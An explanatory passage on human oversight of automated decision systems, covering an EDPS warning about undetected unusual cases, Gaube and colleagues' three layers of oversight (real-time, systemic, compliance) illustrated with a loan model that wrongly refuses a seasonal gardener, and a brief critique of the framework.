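A handover from the system to a person works only if someone notices that the system has reached its limits. The EDPS warns that many systems cannot detect an unusual case and have no mechanism for passing it on, so a welfare office should not assume that the software will refer such cases to staff.

Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs, as when a radiologist changes an AI-generated report. In systemic oversight, developers and others study results across many cases and retrain the model or change the task. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining based on patients' reports.

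The gardener's loan officer could correct the model's refusal if he noticed her winter balances. An analyst looking at a year of decisions could discover that the model refuses many seasonal workers who would repay, provided the bank had approved some of them anyway and recorded whether they repaid. A compliance officer could then make the bank add rent payments to the data. These last two steps take longer than the loan officer's correction, but they also help gardeners whose loan officers did not look closely.

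The framework comes from a preprint that grew out of a 2025 seminar, and its proposed division of oversight into layers still needs testing. It improves on laws that focus on a single reviewer, because it makes someone responsible for finding errors that are visible only across many cases. However, adding layers can make it less clear who is responsible, so each layer needs a named person with the power to act. Gaube and colleagues ask what should happen when effective oversight is impossible. Green thinks the agency should not deploy the system in that case.
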